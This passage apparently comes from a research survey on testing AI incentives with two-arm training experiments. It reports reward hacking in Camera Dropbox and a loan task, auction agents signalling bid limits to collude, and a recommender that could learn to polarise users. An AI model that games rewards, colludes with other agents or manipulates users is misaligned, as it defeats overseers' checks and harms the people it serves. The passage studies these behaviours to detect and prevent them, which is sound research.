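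*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, repackaged the public code and confirmed the original contrast from the released results of the neural-network version, without a new training run. Ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with one learned from examples. The best such system also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The absence of hacking is therefore no evidence that learned approval closes the path.

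### Incentives that exist only on paper

A two-arm test can also compare a system that has only been told about an incentive with one whose situation the incentive has changed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, by Jipu Su (2026), uses "incentive" for something an owner offers an AI assistant, such as a larger computing budget. Su counts an offer as a genuine incentive only if it affects the assistant's decision by changing what the assistant can do or what it gains. A false promise of a bonus changes neither, although it may still change the assistant's behaviour if the assistant believes it.

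Su tested language models on 60 tasks under four conditions, for 240 runs. In one comparison, Su told the model in the prompt that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The success rate was 86.7% with this message and 90% without it, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.62). In the other comparison, Su gave the more valuable tasks to a larger model with more room to reason, and allowed a second attempt at any task after a failure. The success rate rose to 100% overall, and from 60% to 100% on the hardest tasks, which involved scheduling.

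The distinction is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that no message could have helped. On the remaining 15 scheduling tasks, the model solved 9 without the message and 8 with it, so the result is compatible with an effect of 30 percentage points in either direction. The second comparison uses a stronger model, so it measures ability and doesn't show that an assistant responded to an incentive.

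A utility node in a causal influence diagram may represent something that doesn't affect the learner's training. For example, a diagram of a recommender may show later clicks as utilities because the company profits from them, even though training counts only the current click. A test that removes the path to later clicks should then find no difference, unless some outer process selects for those clicks.

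### Reading a mismatch

When the arm with the open path doesn't show the predicted behaviour, the cause may be weak optimisation, poor exploration or a wrong diagram. Farquhar and colleagues describe such a failure in an environment they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected agents under ordinary training to learn to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried this, and even signalled their limits through their opening bids, and their rewards jumped when they did. But they always returned to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did.

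The researchers blame the learning set-up, in which two agents learned at once over long episodes. The prediction may also have been too strong. An agent that agrees to lose one auction in return for a cheap win later takes a risk, because the rules don't make the other agent keep the bargain. A diagram that treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment would miss this risk.

An analyst can separate the explanations with a few extra runs:

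1. Write a policy by hand that uses the suspected path, and measure its reward in the training environment. If it earns no more than the trained policy, the diagram or its numbers are probably wrong, or the hand-written policy is a poor one.
2. If it does earn more, check the logs for how often training tried the behaviour.
3. Start a new run from the hand-written policy. If training keeps the behaviour, the earlier runs had too little exploration. If training drops it, the update rule isn't crediting the behaviour with its reward, or the noise is too great.
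4. Train several times longer and examine saved versions along the way.

The fourth step matters because the behaviour can appear late in training. In the loan task, ordinary training first found a hack that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and only later found a better one that relied on that coordination. An analyst who stopped at the first hack would have missed the multi-step hack that the diagram predicts. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), small flaws in a reward can grow into regular exploitation as optimisation becomes stronger. A null result from a short run on a small model is therefore poor evidence about a longer run on a larger one.

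The opposite mismatch is a behaviour that appears although the diagram admits no incentive for it. A side effect shows up at about the same rate in both arms, like the 6% of episodes in which the avatar knocked the blocks by accident. A learned proxy, such as a preference for long posts, can also appear in both arms, but it should weaken if the analyst varies post length independently of reward during training. The behaviour may also come from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the loan monitor by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, probably because it was already in the habit of leaving it out before the experiment began. If none of these explanations fits, the analyst should look again for a missing path, such as the one the frozen decision-maker opened.

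### A test plan for the two-post recommender

For the recommender, the suspected path runs from the post through the user's opinion to clicks. The control arm stops posts from changing opinions, so the polarising post scores 0.40 and the neutral one 0.50. When posts can change opinions, the polarising post scores 0.55 and the neutral one still scores 0.50. As in earlier sections, the learner tries each post on 200 users and keeps whichever drew more clicks.

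| Stage | Sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that polarising pays when the path is open | 1,600 users per post | 0.55 against 0.50 |
| Confirm that it doesn't pay when the path is closed | 390 users per post | 0.40 against 0.50 |
| Train with the path open | 8 runs of 400 users | About 7 runs end with the polarising post |
| Train with the path closed | 8 runs of 400 users | Usually none do |
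| Repeat both kinds of training with a polarising post that is more clickable in itself | 16 runs of 400 users | About 7 in 8 runs in each arm |

The first two sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Halving a difference roughly quadruples the sample needed, so telling 0.50 from 0.52 takes about 10,000 users per post. The learner needs far fewer users than the analyst because it only keeps the post with more clicks, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

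In the training stages, each run counts as one observation. The analyst should decide beforehand to compare the share of runs in each arm that end with the polarising post. With eight runs per arm, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would detect the difference about 95% of the time. With three per arm, even a split of three against none gives p = 0.10, so four per arm is the minimum. Adding users to each run wouldn't make up for having too few runs, because it only makes each learner more reliable.

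The last stage is a check against mistaking a side effect for an incentive. The click rate in this stage is 0.5 + 0.05·D whether or not posts change opinions, so closing the path should make no difference. If the open arm still polarised users far more often than the closed arm, the analyst would have left out some route from opinion to clicks.

The whole plan uses about 17,000 simulated users. With real users, the first stage alone would show the polarising post to 1,600 people and polarise about 800 of them. The company also couldn't create the control arm as described, although it could compare training on real clicks with training on a path-specific objective.

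### Why there are few such tests

Only two of these projects, decoupled approval and MONA, trained systems both with the suspected path open and with it closed, and both used small artificial environments. Carey says the 2024 thesis has no AI experiments because its approach is conceptual and theoretical. It gives worked examples instead. Carey also raises the difficulty of observing the same case under two interventions, which rules out measuring most incentives directly. Training two groups of systems avoids this problem by comparing averages, but the comparison shows only how often the behaviour occurs, not what a particular system would have done.

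The researchers are also concerned with future systems. Carey notes that the case for worrying about loss of control relies on speculation about what later systems will be able to do. Uesato and colleagues wanted principled reasons to expect that systems would avoid tampering even as their reasoning became more complex. If today's systems are too weak to use a path, comparing two of them can't test a prediction about stronger ones. Small environments partly solve this by making the path easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues chose theirs because multi-step hacks take complex and unpredictable forms in realistic settings. But results from a grid of 16 squares, where the path is easy to find, are a rough guide to what a system would do in a commercial product, where it is hard to find.

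Cost is the other obstacle, as it is for the experiments that identify agents. Farquhar and colleagues kept the cost down by starting both arms from the same finished model and varying only a further stage of reinforcement learning. The reversed monitor is a reason for caution with this design, because habits from the shared earlier training appear in both arms, and comparing the arms can't show where those habits came from.
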